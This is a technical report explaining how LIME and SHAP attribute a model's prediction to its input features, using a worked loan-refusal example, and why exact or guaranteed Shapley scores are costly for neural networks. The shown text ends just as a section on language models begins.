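# Why LIME and SHAP explanations are hard to scale and hard for non-experts to read

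## What LIME and SHAP compute

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Both take one input, such as a loan application, and assign each part a number showing how far it pushed the model's output up or down. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

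LIME and SHAP exist because many models are black boxes, meaning that a person can query them for outputs but their inner workings are unavailable or too complex to read. A neural network with millions of parameters is a black box even to the engineers who trained it, whereas anyone can follow a decision tree with five branches to its answer. LIME and SHAP explain a model after training, using a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged, so the result is called a post-hoc explanation. They assign scores to features, which are units of input such as an applicant's income, a word, a sentence or a patch of an image. A list of these scores, one per feature, is a feature attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that attribution is narrower than explanation, which can also take the form of rules, similar past cases or statements about what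 would have changed the outcome.

Several groups wanted such scores, for different reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote largely for people who build models or must decide whether to rely on them. They argued that accuracy figures can mislead, and cited a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A model that relied on the ID would score very well in testing and fail in a hospital. A developer would struggle to spot this from the predictions alone, but would see it at once if "patient ID" appeared in a list of influential features.

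Financial supervisors generally expect firms to be able to explain the models they use for critical activities, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements. Without explanations, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether a firm is obeying the rules, and unlawful discrimination can go unnoticed. The paper distinguishes global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour and mostly concern developers, validators and regulators, from local explanations, which identify the inputs behind one output and mostly concern the customer the bank has turned down. LIME and SHAP scores are local. In one example, taken from insurance supervisors, a policyholder receives a SHAP-based notice listing the impact of each factor on the premium as 40% for driving history, 30% for vehicle type and 20% for location.

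In practice, the main audience has been engineers rather than that customer. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) found that most organisations that had deployed explanations used them to help their own engineers debug models. SHAP is nonetheless widely used. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that three quarters of the 118 firms that answered its survey already used AI. Of those AI users, 81% applied some explainability method and 64% used SHAP. A new round of the survey closed on 31 July 2026, according to *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026), so newer figures are due.

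### LIME: a simple model fitted near one input

A model that is too complex to summarise as a whole can still behave simply near a single input. LIME therefore fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box, only to the area around that input.

1. Describe the input in features a person can read. For text these are the presence or absence of each word, even if the model itself works on long numerical vectors. For images they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The input becomes a row of ones, each meaning "present".
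2. Make altered copies by switching a random selection of the ones to zero. In a text this deletes words; in an image it greys out patches. Ribeiro and colleagues draw the number of features to keep at random as well.
3. Run the model on every altered copy and record the output. Each run is a model call.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that a text missing one word counts for more than a text missing half its words.
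5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using no more than *K* features. A regression technique called the lasso, which drives weak coefficients to zero, picks the features, and ordinary least squares then sets their coefficients.
6. Read off the coefficients. They are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate

$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 .$$

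Here $f$ is the black-box model, $x$ the input, $g$ a candidate surrogate from a family $G$, $z$ an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ the row of ones and zeros that represents $z$. The weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean for images) and the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the surrogate's outputs move away from the model's. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, and for linear surrogates it forbids more than $K$ non-zero coefficients.

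LIME limits each explanation to at most $K$ features so that people can understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that nobody can take in hundreds of weights, and suggest that laymen may be comfortable with a small number of weighted features. They set $K$ to 10 in most of their experiments.

LIME's scores can reveal that an accurate classifier relies on irrelevant words. "Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's scores for one post gave heavy weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The classifier had learned a quirk of the data set, in which "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

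Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two cases where the method cannot work. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain that label, because the tone covers the whole picture. And if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will fit it. For the second case, they propose measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

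Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and lends to applicants who score 50 or above. The model has three features: income (A), debt (B) and years employed (C). One applicant scores 44, so the bank refuses the loan. SHAP switches a feature off by replacing the applicant's value with values from background data, here past applicants, and averaging the resulting scores. A subset of features kept at their real values is called a coalition, and three features give eight possible coalitions.

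| Features kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 50 | 62 | 38 | 50 | 44 | 68 | 38 | 44 |

Suppose the LIME fit uses each coalition once and halves its weight for every feature switched off, so that the full application has weight 1 and the empty coalition has weight ⅛. The best linear surrogate then has an intercept of 53.6 and coefficients of +9⅓ for income, −18⅔ for debt and +1⅓ for years employed. With $K=2$, the explanation would leave out years employed. The three coefficients sum to −8, so the surrogate's score for the actual applicant is 45.6, compared with the model's 44. A different kernel width gives different coefficients, such as +10.5, −16.5 and +1.5 when all eight coalitions have equal weight.

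### SHAP: a fair division of the output

SHAP is based on a problem in cooperative game theory. A group of players must split what they earned together, and they know how much every subset of them would have earned. Shapley proposed adding the players one at a time, crediting each with the change in earnings when they join, and averaging each player's credit over every possible order.

Lundberg and Lee treat the features as players and the model's output as the earnings. This takes a value function, the rule $v(S)$ that gives the model's output for a coalition $S$, including how to fill in the missing features. They define it as the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in $S$. There are rival ways of doing the filling in, and Sarpong and Commey call the value function often the most consequential choice in this family of methods. For $n$ features forming the set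 $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracketed term is the change that feature $i$ makes when it joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$, because the features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways.

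For the loan applicant there are six orders, and the table of coalition scores supplies every number needed.

| Order of arrival | Income (A) | Debt (B) | Years employed (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +12 | −18 | 0 |
| A, C, B | +12 | −24 | +6 |
| B, A, C | +6 | −12 | 0 |
| B, C, A | +6 | −12 | 0 |
| C, A, B | +18 | −24 | 0 |
| C, B, A | +6 | −12 | 0 |
| Average | **+10** | **−17** | **+1** |

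In the first row, income is added first and raises the score from 50 to 62. Debt then lowers it to 44, and years employed leaves it unchanged. The formula gives the same averages without listing the orders. Income changes the score by 12 when added to the empty coalition (weight ⅓), 6 when added to debt (⅙), 18 when added to years employed (⅙) and 6 when added to both (⅓). Its weighted average is therefore 4 + 1 + 3 + 2 = 10.

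The scores sum to −6, exactly the change from the starting value of 50 to the applicant's 44. On this account, debt is the main reason for the refusal, and income partly offset it. The +1 comes entirely from the one order in which years employed is added after income but before debt. When years employed is added after both, it makes no difference to this applicant's score.

The usual defence of averaging in this way is that nothing else satisfies certain reasonable conditions. *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, gives Shapley's three original axioms, and only Shapley's formula meets all of them. Efficiency requires that if a group of players accounts for everything a game can earn, the group's payoffs sum to exactly what it earns. Symmetry requires that renaming the players only renames the payoffs. Linearity requires that when two games are added together,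 each player's payoffs add too.

Linearity is convenient, but fairness does not obviously require it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, instead required symmetry, payoffs that sum to the total, and strong monotonicity, which means that if a player contributes at least as much to every coalition in one game as in another, the player's payoff in the first game must not be lower. The Shapley value is again the only solution that meets all the requirements.

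Lundberg and Lee defined three properties to carry this over to models. Local accuracy means that the starting value and the scores add up to the model's output. Missingness means that any feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to a pair of models. They stated that only the Shapley values satisfy all three, and that symmetry need not be assumed because consistency implies it.

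That last claim is false. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Amsterdam, gives as a counterexample a rule that picks one order of arrival and credits each feature with the change it makes in that order alone. In the loan case, the order C, B, A yields +6, −12 and 0. These scores sum to −6 as they should, and the rule also satisfies missingness and consistency, but the choice of order is arbitrary. The symmetry axiom excludes this rule. Van Batenburg also found that the formula as printed in the 2017 paper can produce scores that don't add up to the output. Neither error damages the method much. Using the standard formula and restoring symmetry as an axiom in a suitably restricted form, he proves that the Shapley values are the unique solution for a given value function. Changing how missing features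 are filled in changes that function, and so changes which scores satisfy the axioms.

The two methods are closer relatives than they look. A LIME surrogate and a SHAP explanation both have the form

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_i \phi_i z'_i ,$$

a starting value plus one number for each feature present. Lundberg and Lee showed that the Shapley values, too, come out of a weighted linear regression on coalitions, provided that the complexity penalty is dropped and that a coalition of size $|z'|$ out of $M$ features gets the weight

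$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)} .$$

This version is called Kernel SHAP. LIME's inventors chose its weights by judgement, and they fall steadily as features are removed, whereas the Shapley weights are high for very small and very large coalitions and low for those in between. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine gets seventy times the weight of a coalition of five. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the fit to pass exactly through both.

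In the loan example, the six coalitions between the empty and full ones all get the same weight. Fitting them by least squares with the starting value fixed at 50 gives scores of +12, −15 and +3, which sum to 0. Requiring them to sum to −6, the difference between the applicant's score of 44 and the starting value, lowers each by 2, to +10, −17 and +1. LIME has no such requirement, so its surrogate could give 45.6 for the same applicant.

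### Computable, faithful, understood

Before a bank sends the applicant these three numbers, it must settle whether it can compute them, whether they are faithful to the model, and whether the applicant will understand them. Computing them for three features took eight coalitions, and each additional feature doubles that number. A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. A bank can compute Shapley values exactly and still have chosen a misleading value function, and a perfectly accurate chart can confuse the person who receives it. That person is usually a lay reader, meaning someone without training in machine learning. Doctors and loan officers can be lay readers too.

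The literature has different terms for different ways of judging an explanation, though writers mix them up. One is fidelity, which is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's on altered inputs. Anyone who can query the model can measure it. The LIME surrogate above was 1.6 points off for the actual applicant and 4.9 off for the coalition that keeps only years employed. The SHAP scores match the model's output exactly for the full and empty coalitions, but for income and years employed together they give 61 instead of 68.

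Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. It is a stricter standard than fidelity. If postcode and income are correlated in the data, a surrogate built on postcode may match the outputs of a model that uses only income, but it will still attribute them to the wrong feature. The LIME paper calls a surrogate "locally faithful" when it corresponds to the model's behaviour near the input, which is closer to fidelity as this report uses the term.

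Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with the reasons a human would give. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing it from faithfulness. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but misrepresents the model. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also argue that people's opinions of an explanation should not be used to test its faithfulness, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation.

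Lundberg and Lee's user study tested plausibility rather than faithfulness. They described simple scoring rules to people on Amazon's crowd-work site and asked them to divide the credit. Under one rule, a patient's sickness score was 5 with either fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither. People's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or with DeepLIFT, an attribution method for neural networks. This is a good reason to think Shapley's division feels natural, but it is weaker evidence about complicated models, where nobody can say what the right division would be. Jacovi and Goldberg list the paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness.

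An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But the highlighting would contain no information about how the model reached its answer.

Simulatability is whether a person who has seen explanations can predict the model's output on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that users' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict whether it helped them in such tests. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two forms of the test. In forward simulation, a person gets an input with its explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its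 output and the explanation, then predicts what the model will do when the input changes. The loan applicant who reads "debt: −17" and wonders how they would score if they reapplied with an ordinary level of debt is attempting counterfactual simulation. Removing the −17 suggests a score of 61, but the model's score is 68 when debt is filled in from past applicants.

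## What LIME and Shapley values cost to compute

The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so it grows from eight in the loan example to 1,073,741,824 for a model with 30 features. A lender using that model would have to evaluate all of them to explain one refusal exactly.

The number of model calls is higher still, because SHAP averages the model's output for each coalition over the background data. With 100 background rows, even the loan example takes 701 calls: 100 for each of the seven coalitions with at least one feature missing, and one for the complete application.

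People therefore use a sample of coalitions. Suppose the lender draws 2,000 instead of evaluating all billion. With 100 background rows, explaining one prediction takes 200,000 model calls. If each call takes a thousandth of a second and they run one after another, one explanation takes three minutes and twenty seconds, and explaining a thousand refusals takes 56 hours. Small tabular models are usually much faster and can process many rows at once, so this many calls is manageable for a lender using one. For a large neural network, it is a serious obstacle. The scores are also still estimates, because the lender has evaluated only about one coalition in 537,000.

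### When a shortcut exists

Shapley values can be quick to compute even when there are many coalitions, if a shortcut avoids going through them one by one. Similarly, a formula gives the sum of the whole numbers from one to a billion without a billion additions. Whether Shapley values have such a shortcut depends on the model, and researchers use complexity theory to determine which models allow one.

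In complexity theory, a problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A running time that doubles with each added feature grows faster than that. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. This problem belongs to NP, a family of problems whose proposed solutions are easy to check. Counting the possible splits belongs to a related family called #P ("sharp P"). A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in #P. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since anyone who knows the number of splits also knows whether one exists. Most computer scientists believe that no #P-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

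Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, began with the simplest case, in which the features are statistically independent. They proved that computing SHAP scores is then exactly as hard as computing the model's average output. The scores add up to the model's output minus its average, so anyone who has the scores can work out the average. In the loan example, the output is 44 and the scores add up to −6, so the average is 44 − (−6) = 50. To get the scores from averages, they compute the average under several altered versions of the data distribution and then solve a system of linear equations, which yields the sums in Shapley's formula. The number of versions grows only in proportion to the number of features. Any difficulty therefore comes from averaging the model's output over all the inputs it might receive, not from the many orders of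 arrival.

A linear regression's average output is easy to compute because it equals the output for the average input. Logistic regression also adds up weighted features, but it then passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing SHAP scores for these probabilities is #P-hard. With large weights, the curve is nearly a step, so the model outputs almost 1 when the total exceeds a threshold and almost 0 otherwise. The average output then amounts to a count of the feature combinations that exceed the threshold, and such counts can be used to calculate how many ways a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

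A lender can avoid this by explaining the weighted total, or log-odds, instead of the probability. The total is a linear function, so with independent features each score is the feature's weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. But few people can understand an explanation in log-odds. This workaround is not available for neural networks built from sigmoid neurons. Each neuron is a logistic regression, so computing Shapley values is hard for the whole class of networks.

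*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing SHAP scores when a yes/no classifier is written as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with two properties. The circuit must be decomposable, meaning that the inputs to an AND gate never share a feature, so their probabilities multiply. It must also be deterministic, meaning that no two inputs to an OR gate are ever true together, so their probabilities add. A yes/no decision tree has both properties because each case follows exactly one path through it. Dropping either requirement makes the problem #P-hard.

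Even approximating SHAP scores can be hard. Arenas and colleagues studied models that list conditions, any one of which is enough for a decision, such as "refuse if debt is high and income is low, or if the applicant is new to the job and has defaulted before". A known randomised algorithm can quickly estimate how many possible applicants meet at least one condition, to within any chosen percentage. Under widely held assumptions, they proved that no such algorithm exists for the SHAP scores, even if each condition combines at most two features and never uses "not". No fast algorithm can even reliably determine which of two features has the higher score.

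This result is severe, but it concerns accuracy in percentage terms, which is very demanding when the true score is close to zero. It doesn't rule out getting within a fixed distance of the true score, which sampling can do. Like every hardness result here, it also describes the worst case, and some members of a hard class are easy.

### Why trees escape and networks do not

The difficulty also depends on how one fills in the missing features. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared three variants in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. Baseline SHAP takes missing values from a single reference input. Interventional SHAP takes them from background data and ignores any correlation with the kept features, as in the loan example. Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the kept features. The table combines their results with those of Van den Broeck and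 colleagues. "Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists if a standard assumption of complexity theory holds.

| Model | Baseline or interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, or ensemble of trees whose outputs add up | Polynomial time | Polynomial time if the features are independent; hard for the dependencies found in ordinary data sets |
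| Ensemble of trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard |

Trees are easy because a path from the root to a leaf tests only a few features. Take one leaf, which contributes an amount $\ell$ to the score, and one row of background data. Suppose that for $p$ of the features on the path only the applicant's value passes the test, and for $q$ of them only the background row's value does. A coalition then reaches the leaf exactly when it includes all $p$ features and none of the $q$. This game is small enough to solve by hand. Each of the $p$ features receives the first amount below, and each of the $q$ features the second:

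$$+\ell\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -\ell\,\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}.$$

A feature gets no credit from a leaf if both of its values pass, and if neither value passes for some feature, no coalition reaches the leaf. Adding up the contributions from all the leaves and averaging over the background rows gives the exact scores. An ensemble of 100 trees with 16 leaves each and 100 background rows needs at most 160,000 of these small sums, whether the data has 30 features or 3,000.

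Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP algorithm exploits the structure of decision trees. Van den Broeck and colleagues criticised it because computing exact conditional scores on an ordinary data set is #P-hard even for a model that merely repeats the value of one feature, so no fast algorithm can do it for trees. But TreeSHAP typically computes interventional scores, and Marzouk and colleagues confirm that it runs in polynomial time for those.

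Shapley values are harder to compute for a forest whose trees vote. Marzouk and colleagues proved this by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a forest. The puzzle lists $m$ conditions and asks whether any setting of the variables meets them all. They build one tree per condition, which votes yes only if the condition holds and an extra switch is on, and add $m-1$ trees that always vote no. A yes majority then requires all $m$ condition trees to vote yes, so the switch gets a positive score exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Computing the score is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. Here too, the difficulty can be avoided by explaining the share of trees that vote yes, which is a sum, instead of the final verdict.

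Neural networks mix all their inputs in every layer, so they have no short paths to exploit. Marzouk and colleagues showed that a sigmoid network can simulate a weighted vote among shareholders, with one feature per shareholder. Deciding whether a small shareholder can ever change the outcome is a known hard problem, and computing the SHAP score of that shareholder's feature would solve it. The proof uses baseline SHAP, where each coalition takes a single model call, so reducing the background data does not remove the difficulty.

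### Exact scores for small neural networks

Computing exact Shapley values for a particular network can take less work than the worst case. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute exact scores for some networks without visiting every coalition. They use a form of branch and bound that bounds whole groups of coalitions at once and splits a group only if its bounds are too far apart.

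In the loan example, income changes the score by 12, 6, 18 or 6, depending on which features are already present. Its Shapley value is a weighted average of these changes, so it must lie between 6 and 18. Splitting the coalitions by whether they include debt narrows this range. Income always adds 6 when debt is present, and between 12 and 18 when it is not. Each group carries half the total weight, so the value must lie between 9 and 12. The group with debt needs no further splitting, and splitting the other group once more gives the exact value, 10.

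For a neural network, the limits come from techniques for proving that a network is safe. These techniques feed in a range instead of a single number, calculate the range of values each neuron could produce, and pass those ranges to the next layer. The limits are always valid but often too wide, so the splitting is necessary. Where the network behaves like a linear function, a refined version of the technique makes the upper and lower limits meet, and a single calculation can then handle millions of coalitions.

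Boetius and colleagues tested Verified SHAP on small networks trained on standard tabular data sets, with 100 background rows, one graphics processor and a limit of ten minutes per explanation. For up to about a million coalitions ($2^{20}$), going through every coalition was faster. On the largest data set where that worked, it took 9 seconds, compared with 20 for Verified SHAP. With more coalitions, full enumeration ran out of memory, while Verified SHAP computed exact scores for up to about 33 million coalitions ($2^{25}$) in a median time of 316 seconds.

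For larger problems it produced only limits on the scores. On a data set with 60 features, and so $2^{60}$ coalitions, it took 13 seconds to bring every score within 10% of the network's output, but never got within 1%. The paper calls the 10% limits tight, but they can be too wide to show whether a score is positive or negative. On the loan model's scale, 10% of an output of 44 is 4.4 points either way, so the +1 for years employed could really be negative. With the output divided among 60 features, many scores are likely to be that small.

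The number of features was a poor predictor of difficulty. Verified SHAP failed to find even 10% limits on three data sets (hepatitis, lung cancer and online news) that all have fewer than 60 features. But it took only 34 seconds to find exact scores for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, even though the image was cut into 64 patches, which gives more than $10^{19}$ coalitions. The test replaced missing patches with zeros. Most of a digit image is empty background, so blanking out many of the patches probably changed nothing, and Boetius and colleagues report that the network's output was constant across many coalitions. The type of network also matters. On one data set, exact scores took 25 seconds for a network with piecewise-linear neurons and 670 seconds for one with smooth "tanh" neurons.

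### Estimating scores from a sample

Most people who explain neural networks with SHAP use estimates. The simplest estimator is permutation sampling, which averages each feature's credit over a random selection of orders instead of all of them. Each order of $d$ features requires evaluating $d+1$ coalitions, including the empty and full ones. In the loan example, the orders A, B, C and C, B, A give averages of +9 for income, −15 for debt and 0 for years employed, compared with true scores of +10, −17 and +1. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders.

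Kernel SHAP draws a sample of coalitions, with probability proportional to the regression weights given in the previous section, and solves the regression on that sample. Each coalition helps estimate every feature's score, whereas in permutation sampling it affects only the scores of the features just before and just after it in the order.

In *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020), Covert and Lee proposed sampling each coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features, which takes little extra computation. They found that this "paired sampling" made the estimates converge much faster. *Shapley Values* (2025) contains a proof that it helps, based on how the estimates behave in large samples.

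Why it works became clearer with Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They split the value function into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2},$$

where $S^c$ is the complement of $S$. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. To see why, take any order of arrival and reverse it. A feature that joined the coalition $S$ in the original order now joins everyone who used to come after it. Adding its two credits together leaves only differences between coalitions and their complements.

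In the loan example, income alone scores 62 and its complement, debt with years employed, scores 38. Half the difference is +12. The same calculation gives −15 for debt and +3 for years employed. These are the values that the regression produced in the previous section, before its final adjustment. They would be the same if both the 62 and the 38 were ten points higher. Such shifts cancel in a paired sample, but with an unpaired sample the regression tries to fit them, which adds noise.

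One drawback of pairing is that it halves the number of independently chosen coalitions. Fumagalli and colleagues warn that pairing is not guaranteed to help, although it did on every data set they tried.

LeverageSHAP changes which coalitions go into the sample. Kernel SHAP's sampling probabilities were a reasonable guess, and they favour very small and very large coalitions. With 30 features, 13% of the draws are single features and fewer than 2% are coalitions of 15. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) proved that sampling by leverage, a standard measure of how much each data point matters to a regression, makes every coalition size equally likely, or 3.4% each for 30 features. On eight tabular data sets, their method had about half the error of the best-tuned version of Kernel SHAP. Pairing mattered more than the new probabilities,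 cutting the error by a factor of roughly four or more.

Musco and Witter also supply a guarantee. The number of coalitions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features, and with high probability the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ satisfy

$$\lVert\tilde\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2 ,$$

where the user picks $\epsilon$ and a smaller $\epsilon$ requires more coalitions. The catch is $\gamma$, which measures how badly the best linear surrogate fits the value function. It is zero if the features simply add up and rises as they interact. For the loan model it is about 0.13, but finding that out took all eight coalition scores, and anyone who has those has the exact answer already. So the guarantee shows that the method scales well, but it doesn't give a lender an error margin to print next to the scores. Chen and colleagues have since proved guarantees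 for Kernel SHAP as well.

OddSHAP, the estimator Fumagalli and colleagues built on their result, fits the odd part directly. It first trains a quick tree model on the sampled coalitions to find which combinations of features interact, a step taken from a method called ProxySPEX. It then runs a regression on the single features and the strongest combinations of three, five or any other odd number of features. The table gives mean squared errors from their benchmark, with roughly 100 sampled coalitions per feature. The errors are in squared units of each model's output, so they are comparable along a row but not down a column.

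| Model explained | Features | Coalitions | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (small language model) | 14 | 1,440 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 | 0.000046 |
| Cancer data | 30 | 2,281 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 | 0.0000042 |
| Health survey | 79 | 5,864 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 | 0.000058 |
| Crime data | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

On the crime data, OddSHAP's typical error was about 0.36 (the square root of 0.13), compared with 0.87 for LeverageSHAP. OddSHAP had the best average rank of the eleven methods, but it didn't have the lowest error on every dataset. RegressionMSR, for example, did better on the film reviews.

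Explanations of the tabular models use 100 coalitions per feature, and each coalition is an average over 50 background rows. Explaining one prediction on the crime data therefore took about 556,000 model calls.

These benchmarks also mostly test estimators on models whose exact scores can be computed without them. This weakness is hard to avoid, because measuring an estimator's error requires the true scores. All the tabular models in the OddSHAP benchmark are tree ensembles, for which TreeSHAP computes exact scores, and the two neural networks have at most 16 features, few enough to try every coalition. Musco and Witter also tested on trees.

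Results on tree models don't always hold for neural networks. One method in the OddSHAP benchmark assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It beat OddSHAP on most of the tree models but did far worse on the neural networks, where those interactions matter. Boetius and colleagues used the exact scores from Verified SHAP to check estimators on somewhat larger networks. LeverageSHAP again beat Kernel SHAP, but TreeMSR, a recent estimator that relies on tree models, was erratic, which earlier tests on trees had not made obvious.

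### Paying once, in training

Every estimator described so far repeats its full computation for each new applicant, whereas amortised methods do most of the computation in advance. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second neural network, the explainer, which takes an input and outputs all its scores at once.

FastSHAP trains the explainer using Kernel SHAP's regression as the training signal, so it doesn't need a large collection of true Shapley values, which would take too much computation to produce. At each step, it picks a random input and a random coalition, adds up the explainer's scores for the features in that coalition, and compares the total with the change in the model's output. It then adjusts the explainer to shrink the gap. With enough data and a flexible enough explainer, the best possible result is the exact Shapley values.

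The reduction in computation can be very large. Jethani and colleagues explained model predictions for 1,000 photographs from each of two collections, dividing each photograph into 196 patches.

| Time in minutes | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 1,000 images | 454 | 1,090 |
| FastSHAP, 1,000 images | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| FastSHAP, training | 694 | 146 |

On these figures, FastSHAP saves more time than its training takes after about 1,530 images on CIFAR-10 and 135 on Imagenette. A hospital explaining every scan would reach those numbers quickly, but a researcher examining a few dozen odd cases would not.

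FastSHAP is only about as accurate as a decent amount of sampling. On three tabular data sets, Kernel SHAP matched its accuracy after 1,200 to 2,000 model evaluations, and a paired form of permutation sampling did so after 200 to 500. Nobody knows the true scores for the images, so Jethani and colleagues checked whether removing the highest-scoring patches changed the model's classifications. FastSHAP did best on that test, but a version of Kernel SHAP did better when they kept only the highest-scoring patches. Each explainer is trained for one model, so a bank that retrains its model every month has to retrain the explainer too. And because the explainer produces its scores in a single step, the user gets no warning when an applicant is unlike the training data and the scores may be poor.

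### What LIME costs

LIME calls the model once for each altered copy, so 2,000 copies require 2,000 calls. Kernel SHAP needs 100 times as many calls for 2,000 coalitions with 100 background rows. Fitting the regression adds little computation in either case.

LIME and SHAP need different numbers of model calls only because they fill in missing features differently. For text and images, LIME makes one altered input per copy, with no averaging. SHAP would also need 2,000 calls if it used a single baseline instead of background data. LIME therefore needs fewer calls because of a choice about what the explanation measures, and a SHAP user can make the same choice.

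LIME can also appear to need less computation than it does, because its users seldom ask how far the result is from the right answer, which is the surrogate fitted to every possible perturbed copy of the input. With 30 features, there are again a billion copies. Users can measure the surrogate's fidelity on the copies they sampled, but a good fit doesn't show how much the coefficients would change with a new sample.

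### What a guarantee costs

It is possible to guarantee the accuracy of SHAP estimates for any model whose output has known limits. Suppose the output is a probability. Adding a feature can then change it by at most 1 in either direction, and a standard statistical result, Hoeffding's inequality, implies that

$$m=\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

randomly drawn orders are enough to bring all $d$ scores within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 30 features, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that comes to about 142,000 orders. Even if each order uses only one randomly chosen background row, the lender needs about 4.3 million model calls for a single applicant.

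The formula is pessimistic, because few features can change a prediction from 0 to 1. Analysts can instead repeat the estimate several times and see how much it varies. This is sensible, but it takes time and doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. Boetius and colleagues repeated Kernel SHAP 100 times on three data sets, using the largest samples their hardware could hold. This took between two and six minutes. On two of the three data sets, Verified SHAP computed the exact scores in less time.

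A lender with a tree-based scoring model can use TreeSHAP to compute exact interventional scores quickly. Exact scores are also practical for a small network with up to about 20 features, since a single graphics processor can go through every coalition in seconds. For a neural network with hundreds of inputs, no known method is both fast and able to guarantee a limit on its error. Even if a slower method guarantees a margin of one percentage point, two features whose scores differ by less than two points could be in either order. A neural network can encode the lists of conditions that Arenas and colleagues studied, so if the usual assumptions hold, no fast method can determine that order for every network.

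## Applying attribution to large language models

LIME and SHAP switch features off and record how a number changes. The lender's scoring model has three obvious features to switch off and one score to record. If the lender replaces it with a large language model that reads an applicant's whole file and writes a decision with reasons, both the input and the output are text, so anyone who wants an explanation must first decide what to switch off and what to measure.

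### What to switch off

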